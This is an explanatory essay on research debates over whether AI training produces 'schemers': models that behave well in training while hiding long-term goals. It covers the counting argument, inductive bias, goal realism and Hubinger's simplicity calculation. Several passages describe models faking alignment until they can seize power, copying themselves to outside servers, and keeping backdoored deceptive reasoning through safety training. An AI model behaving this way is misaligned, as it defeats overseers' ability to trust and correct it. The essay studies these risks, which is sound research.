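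He answered the objection about ignorance with a longer version of the story about Bob. Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all anyone knows is that Bob ate out on Saturday. Carlsmith would put a "hefty" probability on a Chinese restaurant. He then learns that Bob also went out the week before, when he could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Bob played golf because he likes it better than films. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith would have put a hefty probability on a cinema and been wrong.

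Carlsmith doubts that this should change the guess about the restaurant much. People who spread probability across the options because they know little will often give a high probability to something false, but that doesn't show that a better method exists. He asks critics what probability they would give the Chinese restaurant instead. Similarly, he says that before anyone had run the experiments, even someone who knew all the philosophical problems with indifference should have taken overfitting seriously, and should not have been very surprised if SGD had overfit.

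The golf trip may deserve a little more weight than Carlsmith gives it. If Bob repeatedly chooses rare options, it is reasonable to think that the number of venues has little influence on him. Someone who ignored the numbers completely would give each of the three cuisines a one-third chance, so the probability of a Chinese restaurant would fall from about 91 percent to 33 percent without anyone learning what Bob likes to eat. The absence of overfitting could weaken a count of goals in the same way. But it would move the estimate toward whatever one would believe without the count, and there is no reason why that should be 0.1 percent. Treating scheming and not scheming as equally likely gives 50 percent, for example, although Belrose and Pope would reject that too. They point out that this reasoning gives any event a 50 percent chance, since it either happens or it doesn't.

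Carlsmith also complained that the essay has no replacement for the principle of indifference in cases where it seems to work. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and nothing else is known, most people would put the chance that any particular resident did it at about one in a thousand. Someone who wakes up in one of a thousand white rooms would say much the same about being in room 734. The essay explains that equal probabilities work for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. That explanation doesn't cover the murder, since no one arranged for each resident to be equally likely to be the murderer.

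Larks, a reader, raised a similar case in the thread on Belrose and Pope, noting that counting correctly predicts that you are unlikely to meet any particular person first at school. Larks wondered whether people are usually good at dividing possibilities into roughly equally likely ones but lose this skill when they think about SGD. That seems a promising answer to Carlsmith. The townspeople are interchangeable as far as anyone knows, and a detective who found that one of them had a motive would stop treating them alike. Possible goals, however, are already known to differ in ways that could affect training, such as their complexity and how closely they match what the developers reward.

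### What generalizing models have and schemers lack

Carlsmith was more interested in the other objection, that SGD's success shows which way its bias points. He compared this to learning that Bob, while visiting another city, had looked for Mexican food even though Chinese restaurants were far more common there. Unlike the golf, that would be evidence about his taste in food.

For this argument to work, critics have to name the property that generalizing models have and schemers lack, which Carlsmith calls X. One candidate he tried is that SGD prefers "natural" models, but it is unclear why a schemer would count as unnatural. Another is that SGD prefers models that behave similarly on training and test data. A schemer can meet that standard, because it pursues the same goal on both. Its actions change when it gets a real chance of power, but its goal stays the same, like that of an employee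 who works hard until the bonus arrives and then resigns.

Carlsmith also wanted to know what X predicts about goal misgeneralization that involves no scheming. Training can instill a wrong goal without producing a schemer. In the CoinRun experiment, for instance, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin there. So the bias that prevents overfitting does not reliably select for the intended goal. X therefore has to be narrower than "pursues what the trainers intended", since both schemers and models like this agent lack that property.

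Simplicity is the obvious candidate for this inductive bias, but Carlsmith worries that schemers might be the simpler models. He also considers that argument weak, partly because he thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than any advantage from a simpler goal.

Belrose and Pope did offer one property of the right kind. They note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and argue that a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing subtle signs that it could escape. Researchers have measured this bias, and it plausibly helps to explain generalization. If schemers lack the property, critics have a reason to assign unequal figures. Whether schemers lack it depends partly on what counts as a small change in the input. A few words that reveal a real chance to escape are a tiny part of a long text, but they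 may greatly change how the model represents its situation.

One of the essay's authors compared neural networks with human brains, but it is harder to find in that comparison a property that distinguishes schemers from other models. A critic answered that human brains have far more in common with the brains of bears, or of human psychopaths, than with neural networks, and few people would want an AI to generalize as those do. The author replied that the relevant similarity is that brains and networks both start out random and learn through repeated small, local updates. But a network that became a schemer would have learned that way too, so this similarity does not distinguish the two kinds of model. Humans are also not an encouraging precedent. As Matthew Barnett wrote in his comment on Belrose and Pope, politicians routinely pretend to hold more popular values than they do to win votes.

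Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about the inductive bias would quickly outweigh any argument based on counting goals. He wrote that he would happily give counting arguments less attention if critics have such evidence, and he encouraged them to focus on presenting it.

### Success on tasks nobody tuned for

The problem of selection doesn't affect all of the evidence. If researchers choose a design because it does well on one task, and the design also does well on a task they never considered, their choice doesn't explain the second success.

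In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the essayist Gyges explains why this happens so often. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Some methods still work better than others in practice, because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems. They resemble each other, so a technique that works on one often works on others.

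Gyges finds the same mistake in creationist arguments that a working protein could never arise by chance. Making the protein for seeing green from scratch would be wildly improbable, but it is about 96 percent similar to the one for seeing red, so evolution needed only small changes to produce it. AI developers also build on existing systems, and they train them on data that people produced. Gyges argues that it would be hard to make a capable AI without giving it a great deal of information about human values.

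Language models can succeed on tasks beyond their training examples. A LessWrong reviewer of the essay pointed out that AI assistants follow instructions unlike any they saw in training, and do so in other languages even when their instruction data were in English. There are also failures. One commenter cited an experiment in which GPT-3, after extra training on multiplying small numbers, could not multiply larger ones. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks, which do well on images, generally performed worse than decision trees on tables of data.

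On balance, this is good evidence that the bias suits a wide range of human tasks and that researchers did not have to tune it separately for each. It is much weaker evidence about schemers, because it shows only that competence carries over from task to task. An assistant that cares about the user, one that wants a high score and one that is waiting for an opportunity to pursue other goals would all follow instructions in a new language.

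Gyges argues that human data make human-like values easier to learn but don't show how hard it is to get good ones, since people have plenty of values that are bad for people. Gyges also thinks that small steps are fairly safe unless researchers badly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand their current systems. If a current system were already a schemer, a successor's similarity to it would not show that the successor was safe. Held-out scores would not reveal that researchers had misjudged the system, but examining the network's internal state might. Gyges counts the ability to do so as an advantage over studying human brains.

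### The charge of proving too much

The reviewer's example of the assistants comes from an exchange in late 2025 and 2026, when readers returned to Belrose and Pope's essay. The reviewer disliked much of the essay, including its attack on the idea that AIs have goals, but gave it a "very grudging +9" for its central comparison with overfitting.

The reviewer was criticizing a general objection to AI training. According to the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI would steer toward something other than what its training aimed at because there are many ways to perform well in training. The reviewer argued that if this were enough to show that developers never get what they train for, it would also show that image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful assistants are impossible. All of these depend on a network learning an acceptable generalization rather than one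 of a vast number of bad ones.

Another participant defended a weighted version of the counting argument, saying that the unwanted generalizations still vastly outweigh the wanted ones under every reasonable set of weights they could think of. The weighted argument also predicts that networks generalize, so the overfitting parody doesn't apply to it.

The reviewer replied with the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet people can still guess well because the evidence makes a bias close to 60 percent far more probable than the rest. The other participant's conclusion therefore depends entirely on how probable each possible goal is, and neither side calculated those probabilities. Anyone who claims that training always produces unwanted generalizations also has to explain why it so often doesn't in practice.

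One explanation, from Steven Byrnes, is that a sufficiently capable model could have any goal and still solve every training problem, because scheming would be the best way to serve that goal. More training problems would therefore not narrow down the goal in the way that more addition problems rule out wrong ways of adding. Byrnes noted that CoinRun agents are nowhere near capable of scheming, and he was not sure that this is a good way to think about the best language models either. He would agree that counting arguments are negligible evidence for AI doom if there were some other reason to rule out scheming by models that understand their situation.

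This point weakens the examples on both sides as evidence. An image classifier cannot scheme, so it generalizes the same way whether or not the bias would favour schemers in a more capable system. In Bayes' rule, its success is equally probable under A and N. The reviewer lowered the essay's rating to +1 in light of Byrnes's comment and acknowledged needing to think more about which deceptive strategies the argument assumes.

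Byrnes's reply shows that many goals could survive training once a model can scheme, but it doesn't account for the tendencies the model will already have acquired by then. If those tendencies amount to wanting to do the task, the model has no hidden goal to protect, no matter how many other goals could have survived. The objection that the argument proves too much therefore succeeds against the claim that training never gives developers what they want, but it does little to settle the narrower claim about capable, informed models.

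### Predicting the bias and repairing the data

A commenter on the essay offered another explanation for why networks so often do what people want, which is that people have become fairly good at guessing what a network will learn from a given set of data. The commenter argued that the biases of deep learning almost certainly have nothing to do with human wishes as such.

The commenter described a typical case. A model fails on new data, so its developers examine its behavior and the training examples. They suspect that the examples are too uniform, so that the simplest pattern in them is not the one the developers intended. They train again on more varied examples, and the model works. The inductive bias was the same in both runs, but the developers had changed the data so that the simplest solution was also the one they wanted.

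Another reader defended the essay's remark about economic usefulness by comparing it to choosing a route home from work. Someone could truthfully say that the routes they take are strongly biased toward being short, because otherwise they wouldn't take them. The commenter accepted this but imagined the same person proposing a new route that looks very long on the map. Saying that their routes are usually short would not answer the objection. They might fairly claim to be good at finding short routes, but they would still need to address the specific reasons for thinking this one is long.

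If developers keep adjusting the data until a model passes, the model will probably pass whether or not the underlying bias favours schemers. This supports using equal likelihoods for the two cases in Bayes' rule. Developers also have to see a failure before they can correct it, and a schemer that gives the right answers for its own reasons doesn't produce one.

The commenter agreed with a version of the essay's claim. People understand how networks generalize well enough to predict their behaviour in many situations and design training accordingly; otherwise deep learning would not be useful. People might also be able to learn to shape networks' motives. The commenter had some ideas for training environments that would probably avoid the bad outcomes, but still expected models to seek power in certain future situations. The commenter also thought that nobody understands networks nearly as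 well as gunners in 1850 understood cannon.

### Where the starting odds come from

If the absence of overfitting barely changes the odds, the starting odds matter a great deal, and the counting argument was supposed to supply them. The May 2026 post that used Bertrand's paradox questions whether it can. The post argues that a list of goals is a flattened picture of very complicated minds, and that flattening distorts sizes, as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

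A reader objected that this only moves the problem up a level. There may be many ways to lay out the space of possible minds, but hardly any give much room to minds that value human happiness. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections. The reader then made the argument more concrete by considering every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network built like GPT-2. A tiny fraction of the settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The reader concluded that making friendliness likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the probabilities.

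The author found this a more reasonable starting point than the reader's earlier ones, though still only one of several possible choices. Training does add a great deal of specific information, as the reader agreed. The reader then gave the first figures that came to mind. A superintelligent network with random weights might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. If developers created it from a model trained on ordinary data, the chance might be around 20 percent, and further training might raise it to about 50 percent. The figures have no evidential value, but they show that a defender of counting may expect the original count to decide very little. The reader said that almost all the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the distribution.

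They still disagreed about what to believe in the meantime. The reader compared a count to a mole that looks cancerous, which is worrying even though the sensible thing is to have it tested. The author agreed but would not default to fifty-fifty odds, and was sceptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who claims to predict the motives of future AI with any certainty. The reader then asked whether the author would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. The author conceded that accepting would reveal something about their probabilities, but said they would be reluctant to bet at anything close to even odds.

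## Whether a bias over functions also acts on goals

Experiments on simplicity bias measure which input-output functions networks compute, but the counting argument is about goals. The second premise of the transfer claim connects the two: the same bias also acts on a model's goals. Whether this premise holds depends on how those goals relate to the function the model computes.

### From parameters to goals

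A bias could favour certain parameter settings, functions, algorithms or goals. An algorithm here is the series of steps that leads from an input to an output. Suppose a program takes a whole number n from 1 to 100 and returns the sum of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. It could add them one at a time, multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result, or look up the answer in a stored table. These three algorithms compute the same function because they give the same answer for every n.

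Now suppose the training examples only go up to n = 50, and another program adds the numbers one at a time but always stops after the fiftieth. It gets every training example right, but for n = 51 it returns 1,275 instead of 1,326. Its steps are almost the same as those of the program that adds correctly, but it computes a different function.

In a network, the parameters fix the steps and the steps fix the function, whose probability is the total probability of all the settings that produce it. If the function in turn fixes the model's goal, the same reasoning extends one level further:

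P(G) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f that express goal G

Premise 2 would then be true in a minimal sense, since anything that makes some functions more likely also changes the probabilities of goals. But the formula doesn't imply that simple goals are likely, because the sum depends on how many functions express a goal and how probable each one is.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Belrose and Pope argue that the function a model learns does determine its goals. They describe goal realism as the view that goals are fundamental to explaining a model and produce its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. In their account, a model learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. A self-aware model might attribute goals to itself,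 but the behaviour would still come first.

The distinction matters because goal realism could rescue the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. Suppose a model stores its goal in a separate, replaceable part, a "goal slot", and the rest of the model pursues whatever goal the slot contains. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so Huemer's rule might permit assigning equal probabilities to goals, even though counting functions would still be a mistake. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they also attack goal realism so that this defence would fail even if the rule were right.

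Their most direct argument for putting behaviour first, given in a footnote, is that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible scenario. Anyone who denies this has to imagine a change of goal that never affects behaviour, and such a change would have no practical consequences. They admit that the argument is not airtight. But if it is right, two models that would do the same thing on every possible input have the same goal, so a bias over whole functions must also act on goals, which is the link that premise 2 needs.

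The argument depends on defining a function over every possible input. A schemer may differ from an honest model only on the rare inputs that give it a real chance to gain power. A bias over functions covers those inputs because they are part of the function's domain, even though the training data don't include them.

The claim about practical consequences also holds only for a finished model. Developers often train a model further, and two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms can behave differently after the same further training. For example, changing one entry in the table of sums alters one answer, whereas changing the formula to produce that new answer will usually alter others too.

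Belrose and Pope also argue that realism has absurd results in biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies if the dots are usually flies. Natural selection would not favor either aim over the other, and Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in rejecting the assumption that the frog has one precise aim. On their view, evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

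A reader objected that this should refer to the situations they are likely to encounter in training, or in the ancestral environment, which is an important difference. Another mentioned birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution produced people who reproduced reliably in the past, but many people now choose to have few children or none. Reductionism may make it unnecessary to ask what the frog is really aiming at, but people would still want to know what it will do when most of the dots are not flies.

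### Slots, engines and habits

Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD would build a goal slot, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating the goal from the engine is inefficient. The model would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another, and it could not take shortcuts that suit only one task.

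Belrose and Pope add that even knowing a model's explicit internal objective may not help much in predicting what the model does. In their example, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose N operation plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends both on the goal one might ascribe to it, avoiding lawsuits, and on which plans the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the system is likely to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for the system to start blackmailing administrators, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give such schemes the lowest estimates.

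Carlsmith answered their essay with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the flight would achieve it. He considered the goal a real part of the explanation and thought reductionism might not capture this. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense, but he thought that models that reason about explicit goals as strategic humans do have goals in a more demanding sense.

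Matthew Barnett likewise objected that expecting AIs to pursue goals robustly doesn't require accepting any strong form of goal realism. Belrose replied that the essay had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two labels suggest, and is mainly about whether the goal is a separate part of the model and, if it isn't, whether counting goals makes sense.

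Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that humans scheme even though it isn't clear that they have a goal slot, a single part of the brain that stores the goal. Even without one, some change to a person's brain could presumably make them pursue different goals coherently. People also scheme when someone has selected them for good behaviour. Greenblatt was still sympathetic to a version of Belrose and Pope's argument. He suspected that the first AIs useful enough to transform society would not have the hidden internal goals that the traditional story about scheming requires.

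In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith treats the distinction as one of degree. At the clean end, a model has a distinct goal and a general engine for pursuing it. At the messy end, its apparent goals emerge from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and are hard to separate from its beliefs and abilities. He places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a new task, but they also find themselves taking a cookie as they pass the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency markets. Minds with limited resources will probably keep relying on such habits to some extent.

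How messy a model is affects what SGD would have to do to make it a schemer. In a clean model, a small edit to the goal might redirect all of the model's capabilities. In a messy one, SGD might have to change many habits and patterns of attention together, and a small step in that direction might not improve the score.

A messy schemer might also do its work less well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. The advocate would probably be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror, and so do the job worse. Carlsmith notes that plenty of people perform well for ulterior reasons, including spies in governments they despise. But if schemers resemble the advocate, training for high scores would select against them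 even without a simplicity bias.

### Exceptions that follow from a goal

A bias toward simple functions may not count against a schemer, even though a schemer behaves well except when it can seize power. A function can be simple because a short algorithm produces it, however irregular its outputs look, and "pursue goal G and plan well" may be such an algorithm. As Carlsmith explains, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made the same point about chess. A giant table of moves in different positions could describe a chess program, but saying that the program is trying to win yields many of the same predictions far more briefly.

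A program that adds 1 to every whole number below 1,000 except the primes, which it returns unchanged, could either store a list of the primes or test whether each number is prime. Storing the 168 primes at 10 bits each takes 1,680 bits, while the test takes a few lines of code. If the range grows to 100,000, the list needs 9,592 primes at 17 bits each, or about 163,000 bits, but the test stays the same length. Both versions compute the same function. Under a bias toward short programs, the shorter version determines the function's complexity, so thousands of exceptions can add very little to it.

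Suppose a language model follows instructions except when it sees one memorized phrase, which makes it try to copy itself to an outside server. Nothing else in the model explains why this phrase matters, and every additional phrase would take more storage. Suppose a second model follows instructions because doing so serves a long-term goal, and tries to copy itself whenever it judges that the attempt would succeed. The second model doesn't need a list of cues, because it can use its goal and its knowledge of the situation to work out when to deviate, even for cues that never came up in training. A bias against arbitrary exceptions could therefore make the first model unlikely without making the second unlikely.

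Hubinger and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued over a similar distinction. Hubinger's team had trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a cue, and then given them safety training. Deceptive reasoning disappeared in the small models but persisted in the large ones. Hubinger considered this the strongest evidence available on whether training removes deception. Turner replied that the team had trained the deceptive reasoning directly, and that training might act quite differently on deceptive reasoning that a model had worked out for itself as a means to some other goal. Hubinger answered that the large models kept reasoning deceptively even while safety training was making them produce good answers. The experiment is evidence that training does not always remove existing deceptive reasoning, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce it.

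A short algorithm can plan, but whether that makes training likely to produce a planner depends on which kind of simplicity networks favour. Belrose and Pope appeal to the preference for functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. This kind of simplicity can differ greatly from program length. The rule "output 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd" takes one line to state, but flipping any single input changes the output, so by this measure it is as complex as a function can be. Teney and colleagues' ReLU networks failed on the harder versions of a one-line remainder rule, so networks evidently do not favour every function that has a short program. The planning algorithm's brevity therefore doesn't show that SGD would find it, but it does undermine the inference from a bias towards simple functions to a bias against schemers.

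How much extra planning ability scheming requires also depends on the model's other tasks. If those tasks already require flexible long-term planning, a schemer can use the same machinery. But Carlsmith notes that an assistant trained on short requests may earn much of its reward through local habits. To scheme, it would also have to make those habits depend on a calculation that good behaviour leads to power, and be ready to abandon them. He gives AlphaStar, a model trained to play the video game StarCraft, as an extreme case. It adapts well enough to win matches, but playing well as part of a plan to gain power after training would require far more goal-directedness than the game does.

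### What one should count

If a function can be simple because of the algorithm behind it, it matters whether people count functions or algorithms. Hubinger posed a puzzle about this in the LessWrong thread. A learner has a set of data points that lie along a straight line, and it gives more weight to shorter programs. The puzzle is to find the faulty step:

1. There is only one way to implement the line.
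2. A program that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere, so there are many ways to memorize.
3. Memorizing therefore has more total weight than the line.
4. So the learner will memorize.

Hubinger replies that the first step is wrong. Many programs compute the line, since one can take the simplest program and add comments or code that does nothing.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether one counts functions or programs. Suppose that every program is 100 bits long and all are equally likely. The line takes 20 bits and the other 80 have no effect, so 2^80 programs compute it. Memorizing the points takes 60 bits and the other 40 determine the answers elsewhere, so there are 2^40 memorizing functions, each with one program. The memorizing functions therefore outnumber the line by about a trillion to one, but the programs that compute the line outnumber those that memorize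 by the same ratio.

Turner replied that a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had made the same diagnosis, that the faulty arguments count functions when they should count parameter settings, and asked whether this changed Hubinger's mind. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that version, but that the counting arguments for scheming he liked had always been about parameter settings. Turner found this hard to believe, because Hubinger had said in an earlier talk that there was essentially only one perfectly aligned model. That cannot be a count of parameter settings, since many different settings produce the same behaviour. Hubinger said the talk had presented the argument only at a very high level.

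Hubinger accepted counting over a network's actual parameters but didn't think anyone understands that space well enough to do so effectively. Although the tone of their exchange suggests more disagreement, Turner said this was basically his own position. He later wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much does not, allowing for the architecture's symmetries, and he considered the matter closed until someone produced one. Hubinger, however, thought the basic style of reasoning was sound and regarded experiments as the more promising way to settle the question.

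Belrose went further and rejected indifference in every space. Belrose would weigh parameter settings by the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting values, and would not call that a counting argument. The claim that more parameter settings lead to scheming than to honesty is empirical and could easily be false. Belrose also doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network implements, if an algorithm is separate from both the network and its function. The three ways of adding numbers are easy to tell apart because someone wrote them out, but nobody writes out the steps of a trained network. Belrose and Pope call speculation about hidden motives inside a model unfalsifiable. A reader answered that this would be true only if researchers never learn to examine a network's internals well enough to check.

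Belrose also objected that Hubinger's programs are a poor model of deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that one could easily restrict the search to programs of a fixed size, and that he used the formalism only to avoid reasoning mistakes. Belrose suggested using the mathematical theory of very wide networks instead. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

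Researchers could run a seven-input network on all 128 of its possible inputs, but a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. Nobody can tabulate its function or reliably test whether a given parameter setting produces a schemer, so nobody can measure the two volumes.

Moving from functions to algorithms doesn't guarantee a reassuring answer about goals either. The spare bits in Hubinger's puzzle do nothing, but Steven Byrnes imagined a program in which they determine the goal. It contains only the words "The goal is" and takes whatever bits come next as its goal. This program is shorter than one that spells out "The goal is helpfulness", but its goal is random. The same method that explains why a learner finds the line could therefore favour a model with an arbitrary goal. Real training may not leave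 the goal to chance like this, but the puzzle about the line cannot rule it out.

### Premise 2 on each view of goals

For a goal reductionist, premise 2 is true almost by definition. On this view, a goal is a pattern in the function, so its probability is the total probability of the functions that show that pattern. Belrose and Pope think this makes goals fairly easy to predict, because a model that imitates its training data well will also show the goal-like patterns in those data. But they acknowledge that the data may contain contradictory patterns, and that which of them will have more influence in unfamiliar situations is a major open question. A schemer differs from an honest model only in unfamiliar situations, so the reductionist can say that the bias acts on goals but still has to find out which goals it favors.

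On the clean version of goal realism, the premise is true in a weaker sense. Greenblatt sketched a model of this kind that proposes as many as 2^64 actions, predicts the consequences of each, scores the predictions according to its goal, and takes the highest-scoring action. The goal is a list of weights, one for each predicted quantity. In the simplest version, training changes only these weights. Every goal then has a list of the same length, so a preference for short goals would not separate them. The outcome would depend on what share of the lists that score well in training put weight on reward and what share put it on the distant future. Greenblatt guessed that the distant future might get the larger share, because a capable network makes many long-range predictions but needs to compute a close proxy for reward only once. He described the measure behind this guess as rough.

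Greenblatt's sketch resembles the hospital planner, which also generates many options and picks the one with the best score. But the hospital's classifier scores the text of a plan, whereas the goal in Greenblatt's sketch scores predictions about what will happen, including what training will do to the goal itself. That is why a search could find scheming in his sketch but only nonsense in the hospital example. He assumes that the model predicts all the important outcomes well. The hospital example is a reason to doubt that those predictions would stay accurate when such a large search selects for extreme scores.

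A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* imagined a similar slot in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. If the slot were filled with a goal chosen at random, with shorter goals more likely, the reader would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not be devoted to building anime cat-girls. The author agreed with the general point but suspected that there is no single correct way to encode goals, and therefore no definite answer to the question. If real models have goal slots, experiments on input-output functions provide little evidence about what will fill them. Researchers would have to study how networks represent goals and how training changes those representations.

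Most real models probably lie between these extremes. One participant in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* distinguishes a system that capably pursues the same goal in every context from one that can capably pursue goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the context. A model of the second kind might plan skilfully for a user in one conversation and for someone else in the next, without a lasting goal of its own to protect. The bias could then affect the model's habits, when it plans, and which goal it adopts in each context. For such a model to become a schemer in the usual sense, training would also have to give it a goal that persists across contexts.

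This gives a critic some reason to expect less scheming from models with messy goals, but Carlsmith warns against confusing doubts about whether models are goal-directed with doubts about schemers in particular. In his estimates, he assumes that a model already pursues goals coherently in new situations. Developers also want models that adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and explicit planning is well suited to such tasks. If training for them pushes models toward the clean end, the bias observed in functions will become a weaker guide to models' goals as the models become more capable of scheming.

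## Whether scheming or non-scheming models count as simpler

The third premise of the transfer claim is that the bias which prevents overfitting disfavours schemers. If that bias is a preference for simplicity, the premise requires schemers to be more complex than non-schemers. Hubinger argues that schemers, as a class, are simpler. Belrose and Pope think what researchers know about networks' biases points against schemers, while Carlsmith suspects the two kinds of model have goals of nearly the same complexity. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

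### Ways of measuring simplicity

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith complains that people who discuss scheming are often vague about what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code for a network's algorithm, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. SGD has to spread a limited number of parameters over everything the network does.

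People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it was probable to begin with. If any resident of a town might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it takes less evidence to establish. In this sense, training favours simple models by definition, and calling schemers simple is just asserting that they are likely. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about description length. If a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, nobody can use intuitions about simplicity to tell which hypotheses are likely.

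### Hubinger's calculation

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, posted under his username evhub (2022), compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training, by analogy to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because, in Christian belief, he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but follows it to avoid going to hell. Hubinger thinks there is essentially one way to be Christ and several ways to be Luther, but a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because a model like Pascal can care about anything.

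Hubinger then treats a model as having three parts: a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. The first two are much the same in every capable model, so the difference in complexity comes from the objective. A Christ has to store everything the developers want. A Luther has to store a reliable pointer to it, such as "whatever this book says". A Pascal can store any long-term objective, whose length doesn't grow as the developers' wishes become more complicated. If those wishes are complicated enough, the Pascal, which is the schemer, has the shortest description. He doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly.

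In the thread under Belrose and Pope's essay, he gave a version that works even if the simplest aligned goal is shorter than any scheming goal. It uses three quantities, which have nothing to do with the constants in the earlier bound on P(f):

- a is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal.
- l is the number of bits needed to specify that the model has some long-term goal.
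- b is the number of further bits needed to settle which long-term goal it is.

Hubinger assumes that l is smaller than a, and that a is smaller than l + b. Now imagine writing a program on an endless tape by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance that the tape starts with one particular string of 18 bits is 2^−18, whatever comes afterwards. With the invented values a = 18, l = 10 and b = 15, the probabilities are:

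- The aligned goal: 2^−18, or 1 in 262,144.
- One particular scheming goal: 2^−(10 + 15) = 2^−25, or about 1 in 34 million.
- All the scheming goals together: 2^15 × 2^−25 = 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024.

The aligned goal is 128 times as probable as any single scheming goal, but the 32,768 scheming goals together are 256 times as probable as the aligned one. The value of b does not affect this total, because each extra bit halves the probability of every scheming goal and doubles their number.

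The same coin-flip argument does not imply that models will overfit. A program that memorizes its training data can also do anything on new inputs, but it needs many bits to store the data. In Hubinger's puzzle about the line, with invented lengths of 20 bits for the line and 60 for memorizing, the line is favored by 2^40 to 1. A schemer needs far fewer bits to get the same freedom, since it only has to have some long-term goal. Hubinger can therefore say that the absence of overfitting makes scheming more likely, because he thinks a preference for short programs explains both.

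Belrose objected to calling this indifference, because giving short programs exponentially more weight is a strong assumption. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from treating each bit on the tape as equally likely to be 0 or 1. They disagreed less on the substance than this exchange suggests. Belrose was willing to grant that a learner that really drew programs this way might produce schemers, but took that as a reason not to model deep learning this way.

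### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The calculation assumes that a model's goal is separate from the rest of the model, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. It also assumes that every long-term goal leads to equally good behaviour in training. Carlsmith lists several conditions for this that a goal might fail to meet. The model has to expect that its goal will survive training and that a takeover is likely enough to succeed. The goal has to reach far enough into the future to cover the takeover, and the model has to want what it would gain enough to justify waiting. If only one long-term goal in 256 met all these conditions, schemers would lose their whole advantage.

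A reader of Hubinger's comment noticed that it also assumes only one non-scheming goal does well in training. A model might care about any of the many things that nearly always accompany reward. With 256 such goals of 18 bits each, their total probability would be 2^8 × 2^−18 = 2^−10, the same as the schemers'. Hubinger agreed that his simple version leaves this out. These goals would not be exactly what the developers wanted, but the reader pointed out that a model that cared only about the near future might still be safe enough in practice.

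Scheming may also take extra bits to specify, because a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and recognize when to stop performing. If this takes m extra bits, the odds of a schemer over an aligned model are 2^(a − l − m). With a = 18 and l = 10, the odds are 256 to 1 when m is 0, even when m is 8 (enough bits to store one letter of ordinary computer text), and 1 to 256 when m is 16.

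Hubinger would put m close to zero. When someone at the talk suggested that a schemer must be more complex because it has to model the training process as well as its own goal, he replied that it needs more computation but not a longer description. The network's weights don't have to store what the trainers want, because a schemer can work that out from its knowledge of the world and hold the answer in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input.

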